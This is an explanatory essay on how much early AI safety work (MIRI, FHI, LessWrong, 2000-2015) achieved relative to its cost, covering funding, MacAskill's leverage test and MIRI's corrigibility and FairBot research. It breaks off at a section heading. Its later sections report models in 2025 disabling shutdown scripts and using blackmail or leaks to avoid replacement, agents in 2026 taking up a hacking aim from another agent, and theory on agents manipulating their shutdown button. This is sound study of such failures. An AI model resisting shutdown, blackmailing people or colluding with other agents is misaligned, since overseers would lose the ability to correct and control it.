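# The influence of AI safety work before 2015, relative to its cost

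## The small field of 2000 to 2015 and what leverage means

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, and alignment is the part of it that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Between about 2000 and 2015 the field consisted mostly of one small American charity, one institute at Oxford University, some blogs and a handful of donors, and it spent at most a few million dollars a year. Its members worried about two kinds of AI that did not yet exist. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do most intellectual work that people can do, and a superintelligence would be far more capable than people in almost every field.

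It is unclear how much this small effort shaped later research, the founding of AI companies and public concern, and whether a dollar or a year of work did more good then than it would later. Some of the influence may have been harmful. People who warn that a technology could become enormously powerful also advertise it, so the warnings may have sped up progress in what AI systems can do.

The worry was older than the field. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*, a wiki chronology, lists a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener on the moral consequences of automation. It also lists a 1965 paper in which I. J. Good described an ultraintelligent machine as the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. In 2000, a few people began to work on the problem full time.

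### The people and the organisations

On 27 July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, aged twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins). The institute first set out to build the kind of AI it later warned about. Its stated purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI whose goals are good for people. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky realized only between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. In 2001 the institute launched a programming language, Flare, to help build its AI, and in 2003 it cancelled the project. It moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 and ran a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit, from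 2006 to 2012. It then sold the conference and in January 2013 took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. That April it announced that it would do less public outreach and more mathematics.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. FHI studied large questions about humanity's long-run prospects, including AI, and Bostrom wrote his 2014 book *Superintelligence* there. FHI closed in 2024.

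LessWrong, a website about reasoning well, followed in February 2009. Yudkowsky started it with essays first written for Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson had begun in 2006. LessWrong's readers and writers became known as the rationalist community, which overlapped more and more with effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given resources. In its account of 2009, which Timelines quotes, the Singularity Institute (SIAI) called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment".

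The physicist Max Tegmark, the programmer Jaan Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute, the last of the relevant organizations, in the spring of 2014.

Tallinn was already one of the field's two main early donors. The other was Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist who co-founded PayPal. Thiel's support began in the winter of 2005–06, when he offered to match other people's gifts to the Singularity Institute up to $100,000, and seems to have ended in 2015. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* describes Tallinn as a developer of Skype and Kazaa. He and the entrepreneur Edwin Evans made a similar offer, up to $125,000, five years after Thiel's. The lifetime totals in MIRI's *Top Contributors* are almost equal, $1,627,000 for Thiel's foundation and $1,631,447 for Tallinn, although Tallinn's includes gifts made after 2015 and any matching funds the gifts brought in.

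### How much money there was

The Singularity Institute began with very little money. In May 2004 it told donors in its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), that all funds went toward "a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky". By February 2011 it had a small staff, and it told GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, that its expenses were around $500,000 a year. About $80,000 of that went to Yudkowsky, $60,000 to its president, Michael Vassar, $50,000 to its chief operating officer and $36,000 to Anna Salamon. Visiting fellows got room and board, and some also got $1,500 a month.

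The institute's tax filings go back to 2001, and ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists their main figures from 2010 onwards. The 2010 filing shows expenses of $644,669, well above the figure the institute's staff gave GiveWell a few weeks into 2011. The institute also earned about $159,000 from its programmes in 2010, so the two figures nearly agree if the staff had subtracted the Summit's income from the costs they quoted.

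The usual source for funding across the whole field is *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Sebastian Farquhar for AI Impacts. Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or something as bad) from superintelligence. He counted money in the year it was spent, not the year a donor promised it.

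| Year | Singularity Institute / MIRI income | Singularity Institute / MIRI spending | Whole field, Farquhar's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $0.91m | $0.64m | |
| 2011 | $0.95m | $0.96m | |
| 2012 | $1.63m | $1.31m | |
| 2013 | $1.72m | $0.70m | |
| 2014 | $1.13m | $0.95m | $1.75m |
| 2015 | $1.66m | $1.65m | $3.28m |
| 2016 | $2.36m | $1.76m | $6.56m |

The two sets of figures are consistent. Farquhar has almost all of the 2014 money going to MIRI and FHI in roughly equal halves, and subtracting the amount in MIRI's filing from the total leaves about $800,000 for FHI. FHI's half went mainly to macrostrategy, the study of which large-scale developments matter most for humanity's future. MIRI's half went to a research programme that placed little emphasis on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies today's AI systems. At the end of 2016, after the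 field's spending had nearly quadrupled in two years, MIRI was still the largest technical group, with seven research fellows. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just joined.

These totals are low partly because of what Farquhar left out. Many computer scientists worked on checking that software does what its designers specified, auditing programs or making their workings visible. Some of that work may have been useful for safety, but the figures include it only if the people doing it thought of themselves as working on AI safety. They exclude near-term AI policy too. Where an organisation spent only part of its time on AI, Farquhar guessed the share from its list of projects. The company figures rest on conversations and an assumed $300,000 per researcher. Differences in pay also distort the totals. By Farquhar's reckoning,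 a researcher who left a thinly funded charity for OpenAI would cost about ten times as much afterwards, perhaps without doing ten times the good. The early budgets therefore understate what the work cost, because someone on a subsistence salary gives up most of a normal wage, which the filings don't record.

Even with generous corrections, the field spent far less then than it does now. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that a single foundation, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), gave $409 million in 2025, and projects $1 billion for 2026. The 2025 figure combines $324 million from a fund for advanced AI with $85 million from one for global catastrophic risks generally, and the 2026 figure covers catastrophic risks of all kinds. Both figures also count grants, some of which pay for several years of work, whereas Farquhar tried to measure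 spending. Still, the AI fund alone gave out about 185 times what the whole field had spent in 2014. Tallinn's share of one grant round in 2026 was $34.1 million, about twenty times the total MIRI credits to him over its history.

### Leverage

Given these numbers, an early dollar may have been worth far more than a late one, but that claim needs a definition of "worth more". The most careful one available comes from the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, who was asking whether we live at the most important time in history.

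MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, proposed a test for comparing the influence of two times. Two altruists live at different times, and both care chiefly about how the very long-run future goes. You can give one of them an extra unit of resources, which must be spent on direct work toward that goal and not invested. The more influential time is that of the altruist you would rather give it to. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) defines "influentialness" as how much expected good one can do by directly spending a unit of resources at a given time. A plainer word for this is leverage. For AI safety, the test is whether you would rather give an extra $100,000 for research to someone in 2010 or someone in 2026.

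A period's leverage is how much one more person or dollar could change, which is different from its total importance, or how much is at stake. MacAskill compares the 17th century with the 20th. More happened in the 20th, and it may well have mattered more for humanity, but about a fifth as many people were alive in the 17th, so one altruist could have had more influence then. Similarly, far more may depend on what happens in AI in 2026 than on anything that happened in 2010, but a dollar spent on AI safety could still have gone further in 2010 because so few people were spending money on it.

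Leverage depends on what the people in a field know as well as on how few of them there are. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have set the course of the whole human future but had no way of knowing it. That person would have had almost no leverage despite living at a pivotal moment, because they could not deliberately turn resources into expected good. This weakens the case for the early field's leverage more than its admirers tend to allow. One institute spent part of its first three years on a programming language it then abandoned, in pursuit of an AI that its founder at first expected to turn out moral. It was not in a good position to use an extra $100,000 in 2001. By 2014 it had a research agenda and much clearer ideas about what could go wrong. Leverage may therefore have risen during the period even as more people joined the field.

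Leverage also varied from person to person. MacAskill suggests judging the influence of particular people at particular times, because a farmer in the Central African Republic cannot reach the opportunities that might make our time influential. A rich technology investor in California who had met Yudkowsky in 2005, for example, had options that hardly anyone else had.

There is a complication in the definition that matters for everything said about cheap early dollars. The 2020 version borrows a model from the economist Philip Trammell, in which the good done at a time depends on how much altruists spend, how fast the returns to spending diminish, and a scale factor for the quality of the opportunities then available. In symbols, with *x* for spending, *a* for the scale factor and *f* for a curve that flattens as spending grows:

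good done at time *t* = *a*ₜ · *f*(*x*ₜ)

value of one more dollar at time *t* = *a*ₜ · *f*′(*x*ₜ)

MacAskill identifies influentialness with *a* alone. The 2019 test, though, concerns the value of an additional unit, which also depends on *f*′, or how crowded the field already is. Suppose for illustration that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. The next dollar is then worth *a*/*x*, so in a field that spends 200 times less it does 200 times as much good, even if the opportunities are no better. An early dollar could therefore have had high leverage simply because the field was tiny, even if the years before 2015 were not otherwise special. This assumption favors small fields, however. Research often needs a minimum of people and shared ideas before money achieves anything, so the curve may be flat below that size, where the formula makes it steepest.

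### Recruiting people counts as investment

The condition that the recipient must not invest the money rules out recruiting as well as bank deposits. In a footnote, MacAskill explains that "investment" includes using one's time to increase the number of impartial altruists. Recruiting is a way of saving because the money is spent now on gaining people who will do the direct work later.

The rule excludes investment because, if investments reliably grow, someone living earlier can always match a later person by investing and passing on a larger sum. Earlier times would then automatically rank higher in every comparison. With investment excluded, the comparison depends on what people could do with the money in their own time.

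This consequence is awkward for the early field because so much of its work was recruitment. If an essay on LessWrong in 2009 brought in a student who did important safety research in 2018, then under MacAskill's test the research counts as part of the leverage of 2018, and the essay counts as a good investment made in 2009. Someone can think the money was very well spent and still deny that 2009 was a time of high leverage. The Singularity Institute's mathematics was clearly direct work. A conference that changed how researchers thought and also drew in new ones was both direct work and investment, and nobody has a clean way to divide its cost between the two.

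### The next dollar, and the dollar that happened to pay off

Arguments about this period often confuse average and marginal effect. The average effect is everything an organisation achieved divided by everything it spent. The marginal effect is the difference one more dollar would have made, which is what a donor needs to know when deciding whether to give.

MIRI's finances in 2013 show how the average and marginal value of a donation can differ. MIRI took in $1.72 million and spent $0.70 million, so most of a further dollar given that year would have been saved. Its net assets rose from about $752,000 to $1.78 million, and they kept rising every year until 2019. Spending more than doubled between 2013 and 2015, which a charity without savings might not have risked. But however good the average dollar of MIRI's 2013 research was, a donor could not have bought more of it at the same price.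 Some of MIRI's money also came in large single gifts. In January 2014 the software developer Jed McCaleb gave cryptocurrency worth $500,000, more than half of what MIRI spent that year.

The other confusion is between the good someone can expect to do, which is what leverage refers to, and the good they actually do. MacAskill describes someone in 1910 who knows what Hitler will go on to do and has the chance to talk him out of politics, but doesn't take it. That person is highly influential in this sense, despite changing nothing. Conversely, a donation with poor prospects sometimes turns out to matter enormously because of an accident nobody could have foreseen.

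People remember what actually happened, and they remember the successes best. They still discuss LessWrong, but hardly ever Flare or the $118,803 that two former employees stole from the Singularity Institute in 2009, a sum equal to nearly a fifth of the next year's spending. An estimate of what an early dollar could be expected to achieve has to include money lost in these ways. Well-informed people at the time also disagreed about the prospects. In May 2012 GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a long explanation of why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. Later events cannot by themselves show that this judgement was unreasonable in 2012.

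### Four questions to ask of each case

The budgets above give an upper limit on what most of the early projects cost. The limit is often loose, because a single year's spending paid for research, conferences and a website together. Any estimate of the cost should also count unpaid and underpaid labour.

The evidence about what the field changed is mostly testimony, and much of it comes from people with a stake in the answer. Timelines quotes a claim that the Singularity Summit played "a key causal role" in getting Tegmark interested and the Future of Life Institute started. Such a claim is stronger evidence when it comes from the person influenced than when it comes from the organisation claiming the influence.

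The counterfactual, or what would have happened anyway, is usually the hardest question to settle. Wiener and Good had seen the problem decades before anyone was raising money for it, so somebody would probably have taken it up again as AI improved. In that case, the early field should get credit for the years by which it brought the work forward, and for whatever depended on those particular people starting it.

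A large effect may not be a good one. If worry about AI leads someone to found a new AI company with safety as its declared purpose, the world gains some safety researchers but also another competitor in the race to build the technology.

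## The Singularity Institute's mathematical research and its later use

The companies that eventually built powerful AI had little use for the theorems of the Singularity Institute, later MIRI, but much more use for the problems behind them. The institute's mathematics was the early field's clearest case of direct work, and it has drawn some of the harshest criticism. Critics usually say that the institute spent more than a decade proving things about imaginary agents, and that those companies had no use for any of it.

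### From Friendly AI to agent foundations

The institute's early work was about which goals an AI should have. In a 2004 essay, Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and would act where those wishes agreed. He did not want programmers to write down a list of human values, because he thought they would get it wrong. He described the target but gave no method for computing it, or for making a machine reliably pursue this or any other target.

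Four years later the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who was not on the institute's staff, explained why a near miss could be dangerous. "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) describes what would be useful to a system with almost any goal. A chess-playing machine will win more games if it has more computing power and if nobody switches it off or reprograms it to play something else. A capable enough machine could work this out and act on it, even though its makers only asked it to play chess. Researchers now call such aims instrumental goals, because they help achieve many other goals.

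*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains why an agent would tend to preserve its goals. An agent that maximises some measure of success, *U*, will usually get more *U* if it goes on maximising *U*. It therefore has a reason to stop its programmers from changing *U*, even if it learns that they had meant something else.

When MIRI turned from outreach to mathematics in 2013, nobody knew how AGI would work, so its researchers looked for parts of the problem that they could state exactly for any design. The resulting programme, agent foundations, is mathematical research on how an ideal reasoning agent should make decisions, trust itself and accept correction. The researchers reasoned that people could not know what a real system should approximate until they could say what a good agent would do with unlimited computing power.

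Self-trust is an example of the problems this produced. Suppose an AI designs an improved version of itself and wants assurance that the new version will reason correctly. The obvious approach is to prove that everything the new version proves is true. But if both versions reason in the same formal system, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out, because a sufficiently strong consistent system cannot prove that all its own proofs are sound. MIRI's researchers put much effort into getting around this obstacle, but the same theorem helps when an agent has to trust another agent.

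### Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

The setting is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does, so ordinary game theory predicts that both will defect and get 1, though both would get 2 if they cooperated.

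*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a version of the game in which the players are programs that can read each other's source code before choosing. It starts with CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate, and no opponent can take advantage of it. But if someone writes the same program in another language, the two versions defect against each other. Running the opponent's code to see what it does is no better, because if the opponent does the same, neither simulation ever ends.

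FairBot bases its choice on what the opponent will do rather than on how the opponent's code is written. It cooperates if it finds a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise it defects. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

The outcome is much harder to see when FairBot meets FairBot, because each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other does. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if *X* is provable, then *X* is true" can also prove *X* itself. A system can therefore prove that conditional only for statements it can already prove, even though the conditional looks harmless for any statement.

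Let *A* be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and *B* be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1", and let □*A* mean "there is a proof of *A*". The argument is as follows.

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 1 does, so □*A* → *B*. In the same way, □*B* → *A*. Both follow from reading the code, and arithmetic can prove both.
2. So if there are proofs of *A* and of *B*, both are true: (□*A* and □*B*) → (*A* and *B*).
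3. Anyone who has a proof of "*A* and *B*" has a proof of each half: □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*).
4. Joining the last two steps gives □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
5. This is the conditional in Löb's theorem, with "*A* and *B*" in the place of *X*. Arithmetic therefore proves "*A* and *B*".

Both programs find a proof of mutual cooperation, so both cooperate. They don't both defect, because FairBot acts on proofs of cooperation and never looks for proofs of defection. Mutual defection may at first seem equally consistent, since each program could fail to find a proof and then defect because the other had. The two programs can have entirely different code and even slightly different axioms.

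FairBot's weakness is that it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could safely have defected and taken the 3 points. Barasz and colleagues therefore built PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot has to look for this proof in a slightly stronger system, arithmetic plus the axiom that arithmetic is consistent. Proving that FairBot defects against a program that always defects means proving that arithmetic contains no proof of the false claim that this program cooperates, and arithmetic can't prove that about itself. With the extra axiom, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

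No computer could run FairBot as it stands, because it may have to search through infinitely many proofs. Andrew Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that two FairBots that only check proofs up to some length still cooperate, provided the limit is high enough. Levine (2026) lists how high it must be as an open problem in *Math for AI safety*, a survey written to invite mathematicians into the field, and suggests starting by tabulating the smallest limit that works for two explicitly written programs.

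The theorem is surprising and correct, but it has not yet made any AI system safer, because today's systems don't decide what to do by searching for proofs about one another. The original motive was philosophical. Standard theories of rational choice have difficulties when an agent faces a copy of itself, or something that predicts it well, and MIRI wanted to resolve them before anyone built an agent that would encounter them.

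### The shutdown problem

The other result did not solve its problem, which makes it more typical of MIRI's papers. It concerns corrigibility, which means that an AI lets its makers correct it or shut it down without resisting.

The starting point was a proposal from FHI, *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010). It describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A sufficiently intelligent AI would disable the explosives or the detonator, or stop the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

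Soares and colleagues reduced this to a small model with three steps. The agent takes an action. The programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which. Finally the agent takes another action. The programmers have a measure of success for normal operation, *U*ₙ, which may contain mistakes, and another, *U*ₛ, that rewards shutting down properly. The task is to combine the two into one measure, *U*, that meets five requirements:

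- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the pressing.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
- Any new agents it builds also obey the button.
- Otherwise it pursues *U*ₙ.

Simply switching from *U*ₙ to *U*ₛ when someone presses the button doesn't work. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from normal operation and 4 from shutting down. It will then give up some points to keep the programmers from pressing the button, by force or deception. If it instead expects 15 points from shutting down, it will try to get the programmers to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming on purpose.

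Utility indifference adds a correction, *f*, that makes the two outcomes worth the same. Writing *a* for the agent's first action:

*U* = *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button

*U* = *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*) if someone does

*f*(*a*) = (expected *U*ₙ given *a* and no press) − (expected *U*ₛ given *a* and a press)

If normal operation is worth 10 points and shutdown is worth 4, *f* is 6 and the agent expects 10 whether or not the button is pressed. It therefore won't give up anything to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down properly once the button is pressed, because its final action doesn't affect *f* and it can only score higher by doing well on *U*ₛ. This meets the first and last requirements, and the agent no longer gains from the crude kinds of manipulation.

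This problem follows from the same algebra. For any first action, the agent's expected *U* equals the *U*ₙ it would expect if nobody pressed the button. So before the button comes into play, the agent acts as though nobody will ever press it.

Suppose the agent is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site. With a little extra effort, it could make the machines stop on a shutdown command. The careful version scores 9.99 in normal operation and the careless version scores 10. If someone presses the button, the careful version scores 4 on *U*ₛ and the careless one, with its machines still running, scores −1,000. The correction term *f* cancels this difference because it is 5.99 for the careful version and 1,010 for the careless one. The agent therefore compares only 9.99 with 10, and builds machines that nobody can stop. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however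 little effort it saves and however terrible the result, so the requirement about new agents is not met.

A coin toss illustrates another flaw. The agent gets 10 points if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. It can also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent calculates its expected score on the assumption that the button is not pressed. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent expects 10 and builds the arm. An agent like this would arrange its own shutdown in every case except the best one, as if that made the best case more likely. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", a phrase philosophers had used to criticise a theory of rational choice that recommends the same kind of behaviour.

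They thought that a different way of reasoning about what would happen if nobody pressed the button might solve the coin-toss problem. The problem of unstoppable machines looked harder to fix, because indifference works by compensating the agent for what it would lose. Armstrong's later version avoided the machinery problem but left the agent taking bad gambles, as though it held false beliefs. Later theoretical work has confirmed that indifference generally removes the incentive to interfere with the instruction but gives the agent no reason to look after equipment that matters only during a shutdown.

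The paper also rejects two simpler solutions. The first is to penalize the agent for deceiving its programmers. The agent would still have a reason to mislead them and would search for a method the penalties didn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare the penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. The second is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. An agent told to find out what satisfies people and provide it may study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and will still resist anyone who tries to stop it from handing out drugs.

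These results concern an agent that maximises the expected value of a fixed measure. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a plain-language account of the paper, stresses that they follow from that assumption and require no exotic ideas about machines. They therefore apply to real AI systems only to the extent that those systems resemble maximisers. Soares and colleagues expected the eventual solution to look nothing like their framework.

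### Verdicts on the programme

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which was becoming the field's largest funder, asked its technical advisers and several outside academics to review MIRI's papers. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its agent foundations agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might support. It compared all the reviewed work to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015 alone, and although not all of that went on papers, by this assessment donors had paid a great deal for each one.

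MIRI's later paper on logical induction, released in September 2016, was better received. Logical induction is a way to assign something like probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. Levine explains it as a market in which each statement has a price that changes daily as new theorems are proved. The prices count as good if no trader with limited computing time and limited risk can make unlimited profits from them. A respected machine-learning researcher reviewed this work very favourably for Open Philanthropy, which then gave MIRI a larger grant in 2017. But Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, thought that year that MIRI was about the right size, partly because few AI researchers had taken to its approach.

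MIRI came to share some of the doubts. Around 2017 it began new lines of research, most of them private. At the end of 2020 it announced that this effort had largely failed, meaning that Yudkowsky and Soares no longer had enough hope in it to make it the main focus. In January 2024 MIRI said that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before someone built a superintelligence, and that governments would have to halt the most advanced work. A donor who had paid for a solution did not get one, although MIRI's leaders were judging how much time was left more than whether the mathematics was sound.

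Machine learning practitioners tend to object instead that MIRI expected intelligence to have a clean mathematical core, whereas the systems that work turned out to be enormous arrays of numbers that nobody can read. Comparing MIRI's work to the hand-written logical systems of earlier AI is unfair, since Yudkowsky had long opposed them. Still, FairBot has an explicit rule and the agent in the shutdown problem has an explicit measure of success, and nobody can point to either in a neural network.

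Barasz and colleagues credit the proof that two FairBots cooperate to Vladimir Slepnev, who had written it up in an unpublished draft. Slepnev had reason to judge agent foundations generously, but in 2026 he did not think it had much connection with aligning the AI systems then under development. He described it as a very enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy, left it to others to decide whether it deserved money, and said he disliked overselling.

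A genealogy of AI safety from 2026 lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as foundings, papers and grants, and sorts them by type of work. Foundations and strategy accounts for six of the nine events in 2005–2013 and about five of the 82 events, not counting grants, in 2024–2026. The number barely changed, even though the second period is much shorter, but the category's share fell from 67% to 6% because other types of work grew. The category also includes forecasting and the study of humanity's long-run prospects, so it is broader than MIRI's mathematics.

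The genealogy includes only what its compiler collected, as the compiler warns, and it has far more detail for recent years than for early ones. Its entries before 2013 are all foundings of organisations, so it omits Omohundro's 2008 paper and Armstrong's 2010 proposal. It dates MIRI to 2005, on the grounds that the institute turned to AI risk then. But the institute was founded in 2000, as the Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky's essay on extrapolated volition appeared in 2004, before the genealogy starts. The genealogy is therefore poor evidence of how much theory there was, though it is good evidence that the rest of the field grew larger than theory.

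### What people still use

The problem statements have lasted better than the attempted solutions. By 2025, researchers could use real AI systems to test questions that were hypothetical in 2015, such as whether an AI will let people switch it off, and whether it will seek power or protect its goals to complete some other task.

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models simple problems to solve and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. Several models disabled the shutdown script so that they could finish, some of them after being told explicitly to allow the shutdown. In the worst condition, a model did this in 97% of runs. The same year Anthropic had 16 models handle email at fictional companies, where they learned that they would be replaced or that the company's aims would change. Models from every developer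 in the test sometimes used blackmail or leaked secrets when that looked like the only way to avoid replacement or meet their goals.

It is less clear that these models resist shutdown for Omohundro's reason. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the shutdown test with one of their own models and found that the resistance disappeared once they told the model plainly that shutdown took priority over the task. The resistance therefore looks more like confusion about conflicting instructions than an attempt to keep running. Developers also train language models on many stories about machines that refuse to be turned off, and the models could be imitating those stories. The tests confirm that it was worth asking whether AI systems would resist shutdown, but not the theory of the rational maximiser that first prompted the question.

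During an evaluation in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the aim of hacking the website Hugging Face. According to Levine, they got this aim from another AI agent, not from a person. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) notes that some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. Omohundro's reasoning allows for this, because survival is useful to a goal only until something else serves the goal better. Someone who had learned from Omohundro only that machines will try to survive would not have predicted it.

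Some later work has also built on the mathematics. Duclaux and colleagues have written the theory of proof-searching programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and in doing so settled an open question about what happens when two particular programs of this kind meet. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a machine-learning paper, works through the FairBot argument in an appendix. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) draws on both the FairBot paper and Critch's version for limited proofs, published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. Levine's first choice of a theorem to interest mathematicians in AI safety was the one about FairBot.

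Philosophers have also taken up the shutdown problem. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes building systems whose final goal is to be shut down, so that one that escaped human control would switch itself off. Soares and colleagues had pointed out in 2015 that such a system might manipulate people into pressing its shutdown button, and part of the 2024 paper argues that this danger is not so serious.

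These all suggest that the research had some intellectual influence, which isn't negligible for a few years of a small charity's budget. But a paper can have many readers without making any AI system safer. Levine adds that programs able to verify each other's intentions might use that ability to collude against the people they work for, so it isn't certain that more progress on cooperation between AI systems would be good.

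In 2026 Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher who now works on agent foundations, gave the fullest recent defence of the early approach. He argues that science advances when someone finds new concepts that serve as building blocks for others, and that the early rationalist community was unusually good at this. Omohundro's argument fits in a sentence, yet hardly anyone else at the time could take it seriously enough to build on it. Ngo counts the FairBot result among the community's deep insights, but grants that nobody has yet built on it in a way that makes its depth obvious.

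Ngo's main argument is that scientific theories sometimes hold far beyond the cases that suggested them, while engineering fixes usually don't. A superintelligence would be very unlike the systems engineers can test today, so someone who hopes to affect it through engineering should expect most of the effect to come in ways they can't foresee. Ngo thinks agent foundations is the only part of alignment research that consistently aims at theories that hold this broadly. He acknowledges that he could be accused of promoting his own field, and adds that he dismissed it for his first five years in AI safety.

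Critics answered that intelligence may be too messy for a theory like Newton's, in which case every elegant model would leave out whatever matters. Ngo replied that physics and biology also looked hopelessly messy before their great simplifications. That is true, but people remember the fields where simplification worked, and Ngo concedes that some fields remain messy. Others objected that a real theory of intelligence would help people build more powerful AI at least as much as it would help them control it. Neither objection shows that conceptual research was a mistake in 2013. They do suggest that it was unlikely to succeed, though it might still have been worth a million dollars a year when almost nobody else was doing it.

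### What academics would have supplied anyway

How much credit the early mathematicians deserve also depends on what universities would have produced without them. For cooperation between programs, there is fairly good evidence about this. The economist R. Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates with its own copies in 1984, J. V. Howard did so again in 1988, and Moshe Tennenholtz turned the idea into a branch of game theory in 2004. Academics therefore had the question, a brittle answer to it, and Löb's theorem for thirty years before the FairBot paper. Somebody would perhaps have applied the theorem to the question eventually, but the long delay suggests that Slepnev and MIRI produced the result years earlier than it would otherwise have appeared.

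The case is weaker for badly specified goals, because researchers kept encountering the problem in their own laboratories. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used simulated evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. Soares and colleagues themselves cite this as an example of a solution that meets a goal as stated but not as intended. Anyone who trains AI systems has a practical reason to deal with such failures.

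Shutdown is an intermediate case. The best-known academic treatment, from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley in 2016, modelled an AI that was unsure of people's preferences and so let them switch it off. It cited Soares and colleagues. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Armstrong of FHI published another treatment that year. The early field had already influenced both, so neither shows what academics would have done on their own.

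Around 2020 someone tried to put a figure on the whole academic contribution. The estimate began with roughly 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, and then asked what share of their work would help with the alignment of AGI:

relevant share = *L* × (*S* + *C* × *k*)

*S* is the share of AI research that is about the safety of present systems, and *C* is the share about capabilities, or what AI systems can do. The overlap *k* is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps present-day safety, such as making a system harder to break. *L* is the fraction of present-day safety work that will still matter for AGI. In the estimate, each unit of this work was 80% less useful than a unit from people working on AGI directly. Because academia is so large, its estimated contribution was still about the size of the dedicated field's, though with an enormous margin of error.

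The estimate depends almost entirely on *L*, which multiplies all the other factors. Researchers who responded to the estimate thought that people working on something else would mostly miss the core of the problem, and one guessed that the dedicated field had done about 70% of the useful work. If *L* is close to zero, a hundred thousand computer scientists contribute almost nothing, and the few people at MIRI were working nearly alone. If *L* is large, MIRI's researchers were a small addition to a large effort that would have happened anyway.

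The shutdown tests of 2025 are evidence both for and against the influence of the early work. Any competent engineer would have noticed a language model disabling the script meant to stop it, even if MIRI had never existed. But the early work gave people about ten years' notice that this could happen, and a list of fixes that don't work. When the models arrived, researchers still had no agreed solution to the problem in the 2015 paper.

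## LessWrong and the recruitment of researchers

Through Yudkowsky's writing, the Singularity Institute found many of the people who worked on these problems. He wrote hundreds of essays from 2006 to 2009, which readers call the Sequences. From 2010 to 2015 he wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a free online novel in which Harry grows up in a scientist's home and investigates magic by experiment. Most of the essays and nearly all of the novel are about reasoning in general and hardly mention AI.

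### From reasoning to AI

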